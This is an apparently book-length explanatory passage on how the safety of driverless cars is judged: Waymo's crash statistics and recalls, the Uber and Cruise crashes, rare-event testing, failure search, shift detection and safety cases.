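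Unreported human crashes affect Waymo's comparison too. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for them. If that means dividing the reported number by 0.68, the benchmark without the correction would be about 696 crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. That is below the interval of 79 to 85 per cent, which accounts only for chance in the crash count. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that a confidence interval for the correction is hard to calculate. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where unreported human crashes would make Waymo's advantage look too small.

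Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent against recent models with driver assistance, a comparison that leaves out older cars whose lack of modern safety equipment could have exaggerated the difference. According to Quartz (2026), the research on Waymo's safety includes a collaboration with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, so it isn't independent of Waymo.

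Another objection, which Quartz attributes to analysts, is that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The benchmark partly addresses this objection by excluding freeways and accounting for where the fleet drives within each city. But the police records behind it include crashes in storms, when Waymo may take its cars off the road. The result is therefore an estimate for the conditions in which Waymo chooses to operate.

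Waymo's serious-injury count relies on police reports, and a crash stays classed as "unknown" if the company can't obtain its report in time. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not count untouched vehicles. This keeps the two sides consistent, but it excludes cases such as two other cars colliding as they swerve around a stopped Waymo.

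None of these doubts comes close to explaining an 80 per cent difference in injury crashes. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers in the United States would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

### Other operators

Few comparable crash rates exist for other companies. IIHS found ten relevant crashes involving other operators but couldn't calculate their rates because only Waymo's mileage was available. The Drive argued that the limits of the data were "the real takeaway" from the study. An earlier comparison covered driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco, but Cruise has since closed its taxi service.

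*Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. If the rate of one type falls proportionally more than the overall crash rate, that type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. In Waymo's figures, collisions at intersections account for 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but only 8 per cent of Waymo's. The method can identify which types of crash a fleet is relatively good or bad at avoiding, but not whether the fleet is safe, because a company with twice the human rate for every type would have the same mix as human drivers.

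### The Uber and Cruise crashes

Two earlier crashes strongly influenced the industry. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

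The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. In the software, the assumption of clean sensing failed because the prediction stage relied on class labels that kept changing. The evidence for this is strong, since investigators had the car's own data.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. They reported in January 2024 that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had not tracked the pedestrian under the car.

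Pulling over after a minor side impact would have been reasonable, so the rule failed mainly because the car had misjudged the situation. The finding of a sensing failure is also fairly firm here, although Cruise paid for the inquiry. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise's managers had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. Companies' own accounts therefore need some caution, including those from Waymo, the source of most of what follows about causes.

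### School buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus lets children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, passing near students getting off. The fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

A US safety recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, which for a driverless fleet is usually a software update. Waymo filed one for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In it, Waymo attributed the fault to an interaction between two features. One was meant to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend, introduced in a software release dated 20 August.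 With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car waiting for a stopped bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

The first feature was already present without causing this behaviour. A change in one module exposed a wrong priority in another, although school buses and the law had stayed the same. The main failure was in the objective, which ranked getting out of the way above staying put. The planner also relied on a faulty prediction without allowing for the chance that it was wrong. This explanation is well supported for the original fault, because Waymo's engineers had the software and the logs, and the remedy reversed the priority. It is unclear from the filing whether either feature used machine learning.

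Waymo installed the update on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. It believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had made updates. Some could have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but later incidents could not. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

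On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). In one of the 19 violations the Austin district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

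Most incidents came after the update, but the fleet also drove much further in that time, so the update may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. In the first half of 2026 alone, Waymo's cars covered at least 92 million miles in the four cities for which both totals are available. Over that distance, even an update that prevented four out of five violations would have left about as many after it as before. The later incidents do show that the problem continued, but until NHTSA finds their causes, nobody can say whether the same wrong priority was involved or which assumption failed.

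### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo reported that its cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a closed ramp in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

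Waymo gave two causes for the defect: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a failure of perception, and they gave too high a priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which would be a failure of the objective. It attributed the entries into construction zones in Phoenix to the first cause. For the Bay Area it joined the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many cars recognised the cones and drove through anyway.

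Construction zones are a plausible source of distribution shift because their layout changes from night to night and they are rare compared with ordinary freeway driving. The filing is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because it does not describe the training data. The zones were on roads where Waymo had chosen to operate, so they are comparable to the rare European traffic sign.

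Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June all the driverless vehicles had software to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow down near them. Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the next recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones.

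The following day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed lanes and the other over manual traffic control.

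*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents showing that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, lists a press report that gives 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy at the end of November. The notice describes a failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes, so the fault may again lie in both sensing and the choice of action.

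These incidents come in clusters because all the cars run similar software and encounter the same cones. A misread closure that would be an isolated mistake for a human driver can therefore send one car after another into the same work zone. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on only three days. Like near-identical video frames, they are not all independent observations.

### People hidden from view

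The second November recall followed a collision that happened while a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

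The car has to keep the officer's last instruction in memory once the signal is out of view, just as it has to keep track of a pedestrian behind a parked van. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which is consistent with a memory failure. The public accounts don't establish whether the software lost the officer from memory or kept the instruction but gave it too little weight. Open-loop tests would have trouble detecting such a fault if, like the Toyota recordings, they contain few people directing traffic.

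On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who had also been hidden from view. According to the NHTSA document opening the investigation, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

No sensor on the car could have detected the child through the SUV, but the time and place suggested that children might appear. It is unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly. If so, the software failed to weigh a hidden risk properly. If no reasonable speed would have prevented the crash, it does not show that any of the three assumptions failed. As of late November, NHTSA had not published a finding, and the NTSB also had an open investigation. Unlike the school bus violations, this crash counts in Waymo's injury statistics.

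### Flooded roads

The May 2026 flood recall points to a fault in how Waymo's cars responded to water they had detected, rather than to a condition outside the training data. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes the incident behind the filing, in which an unoccupied car detected flooding on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April and continued at reduced speed.

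The car had therefore recognised the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Waymo's description supports this reading, at least for that defect. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but the software apparently gave too little weight to the chance that the water was deep. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to an NHTSA letter about the recall, an interim remedy restricted operation in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. This in effect narrowed Waymo's operational design domain. A permanent remedy was still in development.

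That approach works only if the company withdraws its cars before the streets flood. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., and it was still paused at 3 p.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets and another disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance.

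Some cars were probably already on the road when conditions exceeded what the system could handle. The evidence is thin, since it comes from press reports and the company's statement, and it does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the water, recognised it but drove in anyway, or stopped before it rose around them. A software fault is possible in all three cases, but in the last the main error may have been keeping the cars in service too long.

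### Why both records can be right

An average crash rate depends mostly on ordinary driving, so a fleet could be dangerous in a rare condition and still be much safer than human drivers overall. Suppose such a condition makes up one mile in 10,000, and Waymo's cars have 377 injury crashes per million miles there, 100 times the average human rate. If they crash at their current rate everywhere else, their overall rate rises from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers falls only from 82 to 81 per cent.

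Most of the failures in the recalls also do not appear in the crash statistics. The 12 citations for passing school buses came within about seven weeks and 14 million miles, a rate of roughly 0.8 per million miles. That is slightly higher than Waymo's rate of injury crashes, but none of these incidents count toward that rate because none ended in a collision. Entering a closed freeway lane does not count either. Even if a car had hit something there, the crash could not be compared with the human benchmark, which excludes freeways.

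A lack of collisions is weak evidence that such behaviour is harmless. If cars illegally pass 12 buses without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each pass could be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The true chance is probably far lower, because the cars were still using their sensors to detect and avoid people. But showing this from collision records alone would take many more illegal passes, so regulators act on the violations themselves.

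The recall figures don't include how many lane closures the cars handled correctly or how many school buses they stopped for. The eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November would mean one failure in nine if the fleet met 100 closures, and about one in 900 if it met 10,000. The figures also depend on monitoring, since a school district that documents violations will find more of them. Human drivers who pass a bus may be fined, but they never cause a recall. The number of recalls is therefore a poor way to compare Waymo with human drivers, or with a company that reports less.

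Unlike crash rates, recalls show how a failure happens. The flood recall, for example, identifies a problem in how the car responds to water it has already detected, which a low crash rate would not reveal. Repeated incidents after a remedy also show that a fix can pass the company's own validation and still be incomplete.

Software updates make the crash record a weaker guide to the future. The 271 million miles cover many releases, and the one that caused the school bus fault was in wide use for only about 18 million of them. At Waymo's usual rate, about 12 injury crashes would occur over that distance, so people would probably notice within nine weeks if a release doubled the rate. Serious crashes are much rarer. Even if a release made them ten times as frequent, the expected number over the same distance would be only two, with about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none.

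## Estimating failures before release

Crash records only cover software that is already on the road, so before release a developer has to use test drives, simulations and recordings to estimate how often a new version will fail. The worst failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably not produce any.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the rate were above $3/n$, that chance would be below 5 per cent, because $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

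In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had nearly done so by June 2026, but over many software releases.

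The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

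Strictly, these miles are evidence only about the software that drove them. If most of a new release is unchanged, a developer can reasonably argue that the old miles still provide some evidence about it. But a small change can make a long record misleading. Waymo's school bus fault appeared when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature.

Road testing can reveal failures that nobody has imagined, because nobody has to design the situations, but it will usually miss failures that are rare compared with the distance driven. A fault that appears on average once in 100 million miles has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 10 million.

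### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper, but if dangerous events are as rare in the simulator as in real traffic, nearly all the computing goes into uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes those events common and then corrects for the change. The simulator draws each scenario $x$ from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the natural one, $p$, and weights each crash by the ratio of the two:

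$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

In the discussion of learning theory, the same kind of weight corrected for the share of night images, but here the developer chooses the distribution that generates the data.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10 per cent would take about 10 million ordinary runs. If the simulator instead includes a close cut-in in half of the runs, each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The car would crash about 100 times in 2,000 runs, giving an estimate of $100\times0.0002/2{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000, with about the same precision.

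Suppose the car also has a second fault that nobody knows about. One encounter in 1,000 involves a person pushing a bicycle, and the car hits one in 20 of these people. The true crash rate is now 6 in 100,000. But the 2,000 altered runs contain only about one such encounter, and the car has a 95 per cent chance of getting through it without hitting anyone. The test would still give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, with a reassuringly small standard error. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The method is right on average, but almost any single test would be badly wrong.

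Ordinary sampling can also miss rare failures. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that it can dangerously underestimate a failure rate and that the error is extremely hard to detect. They used a neural network to choose $q$ and needed 43 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same precision.

The ideal $q$ would contain only the scenarios in which the car crashes, in their natural proportions, but finding those scenarios is the purpose of the test. Developers therefore often start with a simple driver model that stands in for the car. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a test in which the car overtook two other vehicles. When they designed the traffic around a stand-in that was more cautious than the driver model under test, the estimate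 failed to converge to the correct crash rate, probably because the traffic left out situations in which only the less cautious driver would crash.

Combining three stand-ins with different driving styles gave the correct rate for all three vehicles tested and took 27 to 36 times fewer runs than natural traffic. Adjusting the combination for each vehicle increased that reduction to 43 to 46 times. Even so, each estimate took 1.5 to 3.7 million runs.

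### The 2023 study in *Nature*

Long scenarios make the weights unstable. A 20-second drive at ten steps a second has 200 steps. If the altered traffic makes the other driver's action at every step 10 per cent more likely than in natural traffic, the weight for the whole drive falls to about one in 190 million. A few runs with much larger weights would then determine the estimate. A group led by University of Michigan researchers avoids this by altering only critical actions at critical moments and leaving the rest of the traffic natural.

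In a 2023 study in *Nature*, the group trained the virtual drivers by dense reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because almost every step is uneventful and crashes are too rare to provide much training signal. The dense version removes the uneventful steps and joins the critical ones together, so that training can link a crash to the decisions that led to it. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), real cars drove on two test tracks while software surrounded them with virtual vehicles. The method reduced the miles needed for testing by 99.99 per cent, which would cut 275 million miles to 27,500.

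The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic, however large the saving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as under $p$, the car in the first example crashes twice as often as the test estimates, and extra runs would not reveal the mistake. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the results reflect what happens in the real world. The paired trials described earlier can provide such evidence.

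*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers use this method before companies deploy cars on a large scale. Testers would first put a car through set scenarios, as in a learner's driving test. They would then place it in altered traffic to estimate its crash rate within its operational design domain and look for unknown failures. The paper cites a finding that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so tests should not be limited to unusual situations.

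The tests measure how the car responds to traffic when its sensors and software are otherwise working properly, so they don't cover faults such as a perception network overlooking a pedestrian. Altering the traffic can reveal unknown failures, but only those caused by new combinations of things the simulator already contains, such as a cut-in followed by hard braking ahead. A flooded street or a police officer's hand signal will not appear unless somebody has modelled it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the scenarios more realistic, but it favours kinds of crash that have already happened.

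### Searching for crashes

Engineers fixing a fault need examples of it more than an estimate of its frequency. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched in simulation for crashes by a commercial driving system for trucks. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway, and software added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The typical error along the road grew from about 1 metre at close range to 2 metres at 50 metres.

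With random errors, the truck did not crash once in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, its crash rate under those conditions was below about 0.15 per cent. Warner and colleagues then tried two search methods:

- Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the errors. The adversary earns more for likelier errors and loses points if the truck avoids a crash, especially if it keeps its distance. After 1,000 training runs, the truck crashed in 94.6 per cent of 300 test runs.
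- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the 30 per cent of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, generates new sequences and repeats the process. The truck crashed in 3.1 per cent of 300 test runs.

Both methods choose errors that cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The second method's crashes are arguably more useful because they involved much likelier errors and were more varied than the adversary's, which tend to repeat one pattern. Of the nine crashes the second method found, four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

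The search covered only errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, so it could not show what happens when the truck fails to detect that vehicle. It also scored the errors at successive moments as if they were independent. A misaligned sensor may repeat the same large error at every moment, and such a sequence would be scored as almost impossible. The team set the size of the errors at the upper limit for an acceptable sensor instead of measuring a real one, so even crashes involving errors scored as likely may be rare on an actual truck.

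*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes subset simulation, which estimates the rate of a rare crash by approaching it in stages. Suppose another vehicle comes within 5 metres in 1 per cent of runs, within 1 metre in 5 per cent of those, and hits the car in 2 per cent of the runs that get that close. The crash rate is $0.01\times0.05\times0.02$, or 1 in 100,000, and each stage is common enough to estimate separately. This method works well when crashes develop through near misses, but it can overlook a crash that begins in a run that seemed safe.

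### Accuracy on unlabelled recordings

Recordings from a new city contain situations that no simulator designer thought of. Labelling them is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. The simplest method is to use the model's average confidence as the estimate. If a pedestrian detector is 96 per cent confident on average, and its confidence matches its accuracy, it is right about 96 per cent of the time. But Sinha and colleagues point out that this match is hard to preserve under distribution shift, and that classifiers are often wrong with high confidence on out-of-distribution images.

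Another method compares two models. Suppose two pedestrian detectors give different yes-or-no answers on a share $D$ of the new images, and both are wrong on a share $S$. Exactly one detector is wrong on each image where they differ, so their average error rate is

$$\bar e=\frac{D}{2}+S .$$

The developer can measure $D$ without labels. If the detectors differ on 12 per cent of images, their average error rate is at least 6 per cent. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, $S$ is small and the average is about 6.4 per cent. But detectors trained on similar data tend to have similar weaknesses, so their error rate can be much higher than the minimum. For example, if both miss people in dark clothing in 10 per cent of the images, the average is 16 per cent, although $D$ is still 12 per cent.

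A developer with many models can also use accuracy on the line, a pattern in which accuracy on new data rises steadily with accuracy on old data. The method assumes that agreement between pairs of models follows the same line. For instance, one pair might agree on 90 per cent of old images and 78.3 per cent of new ones, and another pair on 93 and 83.5 per cent. On the probit scale, both pairs lie on the line from the earlier example, with $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, so the developer would predict that a model that is 95 per cent accurate on the old images will be 87.4 per cent accurate on the new ones.

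This prediction fails when accuracy and agreement follow different lines, or when accuracy follows no line, as with the tissue slides from a new hospital. The developer needs labels to rule out either case. As in the two-worlds arguments above, any label-free method gives the same estimate for two cities that produce the same images, even if the correct answers differ.

To fill much of this gap, the developer could label 300 images chosen at random from those on which the two detectors agree. If none of the shared answers is wrong, the rule of three implies that the detectors share an error on at most about 1 per cent of such images. These labels can reveal an unexpected weakness if it is common in the recordings, but not one that appears only in conditions the recordings lack.

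### Unusual inputs and failures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flag inputs that differ from the training data. A typical detector uses a network's internal features to measure how far an image is from the nearest training images, and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. Developers can run the detector on new recordings before release to find conditions that need more data, or on the car itself to warn of trouble.

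An unusual input does not always cause a failure. A car with a strange paint pattern may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to detect. Familiar inputs can also cause failures. Hodge and colleagues describe a model that never learned one traffic sign because its developers had chosen the training settings with the best overall score. The sign is in the training data, so a detector for unfamiliar images would not be expected to flag it. Such a detector would also have added little in Waymo's flood incident, because the car had already detected the water.

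Detectors miss some inputs that they should flag and raise false alarms on harmless ones. Suppose one scene in 10,000 leads to a failure, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those scenes and 1 per cent of the rest. In a million scenes, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be for a real failure. A car that met a new scene every ten seconds and stopped at each alarm would stop about every 17 minutes.

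Developers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from ordinary driving. To measure its miss rate, they need examples of the inputs it should catch, and the result applies only to similar inputs. For example, a detector that flags 95 per cent of foreign traffic signs may still miss most flooded roads.

### Detectors that watch a stream

A long run of slightly odd images may mean that a camera has slipped, though a single odd image may mean little. The shift detector in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) works like a gambler betting against the assumption that the images are i.i.d. For each new image, it finds the distance to the most similar earlier image and ranks that distance among the corresponding distances for all images so far. If the images are i.i.d., every rank is equally likely.

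The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the ranks will not be evenly spread. While the data are i.i.d., the expected capital stays at 1, so a detector that raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the stream. For example, each bet could multiply the capital by 1.5 if the new distance is in the upper half of the ranking and by 0.5 if it is in the lower half. If a change in lighting then puts 90 per cent of new images in the upper half, the capital will typically reach 20 after about ten images.

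This guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. In the earlier example of the robot with a mirrored camera, the mix of observations stayed the same, so the gambler could not have expected to win, and the test would probably have missed the change. The limit on false alarms also assumes that ordinary data is i.i.d., but video from a car is not, so driving out of a tunnel could trigger a false alarm every day.

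A correctly detected shift can also be a poor predictor of failure. In Majumdar's simulated example, the colours of a table and bowl changed slightly during a series of robot demonstrations, and the detector responded strongly. But an ordinary policy trained on those demonstrations worked well with colours close to those in training and failed only when the colours were very different.

### Predictive red teaming

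Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, turned an anomaly detector into a forecast of how often a robot will succeed after a change of scene. Their method, RoboART, needs no physical trials in the changed scene:

1. Collect camera images from the start of ordinary attempts at a task.
2. Ask an image editor for a change, such as a person standing close to the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four edits, or rejects them all.
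3. Measure how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the policy's internal features.
4. Flag the images above a threshold, and take the share that remains unflagged as the predicted success rate.

The team set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's usual failure rate. Their two grasping policies succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, so the threshold flagged about 35 per cent of ordinary images. If it then flagged 90 of 100 images with a raised table, the predicted success rate would be 10 per cent. The threshold makes the flagging rate match the failure rate under ordinary conditions, but they are not guaranteed to match after conditions change. Even under ordinary conditions, the flagged images may not be the ones on which the robot fails.

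Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They tested twelve changes, including coloured lights, new table colours, extra objects and a different table height. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and real order of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7. For the first policy, RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would do far more harm than a person standing nearby. The real success rate fell to about 10 per cent when the table height changed by a few centimetres, but hardly changed when a person stood nearby.

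These forecasts are good enough to decide which conditions to test first, but not to accept a robot without testing it. Each real success rate comes from about 20 trials and has a standard error of up to 11 points, so some of the apparent forecast error may be noise in the trials. The team also ran the detector on real images of the changed scenes instead of edited ones. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, so more realistic editing alone may not improve the forecasts much. However, this check used only about a fifth as many images.

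The team then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was forecast to do worst. Further training on these data made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions and two to five times as successful with other lights and table colours. But the experiment did not include a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from other conditions, so it does not show how much the forecasts contributed to the improvement.

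RoboART can find unexpected weaknesses, but only among the changes people think to try. It also examines only the start of each attempt, so it cannot predict the effect of an object that moves later. Google DeepMind's Veo tests, described earlier, let the policy act in a predicted video, so they can reveal some failures that develop during a task.

The image editor also leaves shadows unchanged when it alters the lighting, and it may place a new object inconsistently across two camera views. Better editing could correct both faults, but it could not represent changes that don't affect appearance, such as an object becoming heavier. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using physical simulation for such changes, which brings back the sim-to-real gap their method was meant to avoid.

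## How developers and regulators decide that a system is ready

Estimated failure rates cannot settle whether a company should put a new release on the road, so developers combine many kinds of incomplete evidence. Someone then has to decide whether it is enough. In Europe, a public authority takes part in that decision before a car goes on sale, while federal rules in the United States leave it mostly to the company.

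### The usual release sequence

Companies follow broadly the same steps, although they repeat them for every release and often work on several at once.

1. Define the operational design domain (ODD), such as city streets up to a certain speed in no more than light fog.
2. List the hazards. Waymo looks for them in the car's equipment, in its driving and in the service around it, such as roadside assistance.
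3. Build a catalogue of scenarios from crash records, recorded drives and the judgement of experts.
4. Test the software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver.
5. Run the software silently, in what engineers often call shadow mode. A human or an older release drives, while the new software receives the live sensor data and plans its own actions for comparison.
6. Release the software in stages.
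7. Monitor the fleet and add what goes wrong to the hazard list and the tests.

Silent running exposes the software to real traffic without risk, but it is an open-loop test. If the new software would have braked two seconds earlier than the driver, the recording can't show how the car behind would have reacted, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the encounter.

In the last two steps, Waymo can limit the harm from its own mistakes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rolls out a release gradually in each city and caps the fleet's total mileage. The company can also allow fewer miles in a city where the weather or the roads make the outcome less certain.

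Suppose the evidence before release rules out only rates above 0.5 serious crashes per million miles. Capping the first stage at 2 million miles then keeps the expected number of serious crashes to 1 or fewer. But a release with a rate of 0.5 would have a 37 per cent chance ($e^{-1}$) of completing those miles without a serious crash. A first stage without a serious crash is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless the company also learns from near misses and minor violations.

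### Inside Waymo's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries adopted safety cases before carmakers did, often after disasters. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. Its top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how industry standards define safety.

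Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) distinguishes the safety framework from the safety case. The framework is the set of methods and approval rules that staff apply to each release, and the safety case is the argument that the framework is sound. The safety case is therefore largely an argument that Waymo's process will stop a dangerous release, and each release still has to go through that process.

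The 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for the review.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by others, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
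| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Events close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
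| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with the option of suspending service |

Some of these criteria measure driving, while others measure whether engineers have completed a process. Meeting the risk-management criterion, for example, depends partly on whether staff review and resolve open issues on time.

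### From a claim to its evidence

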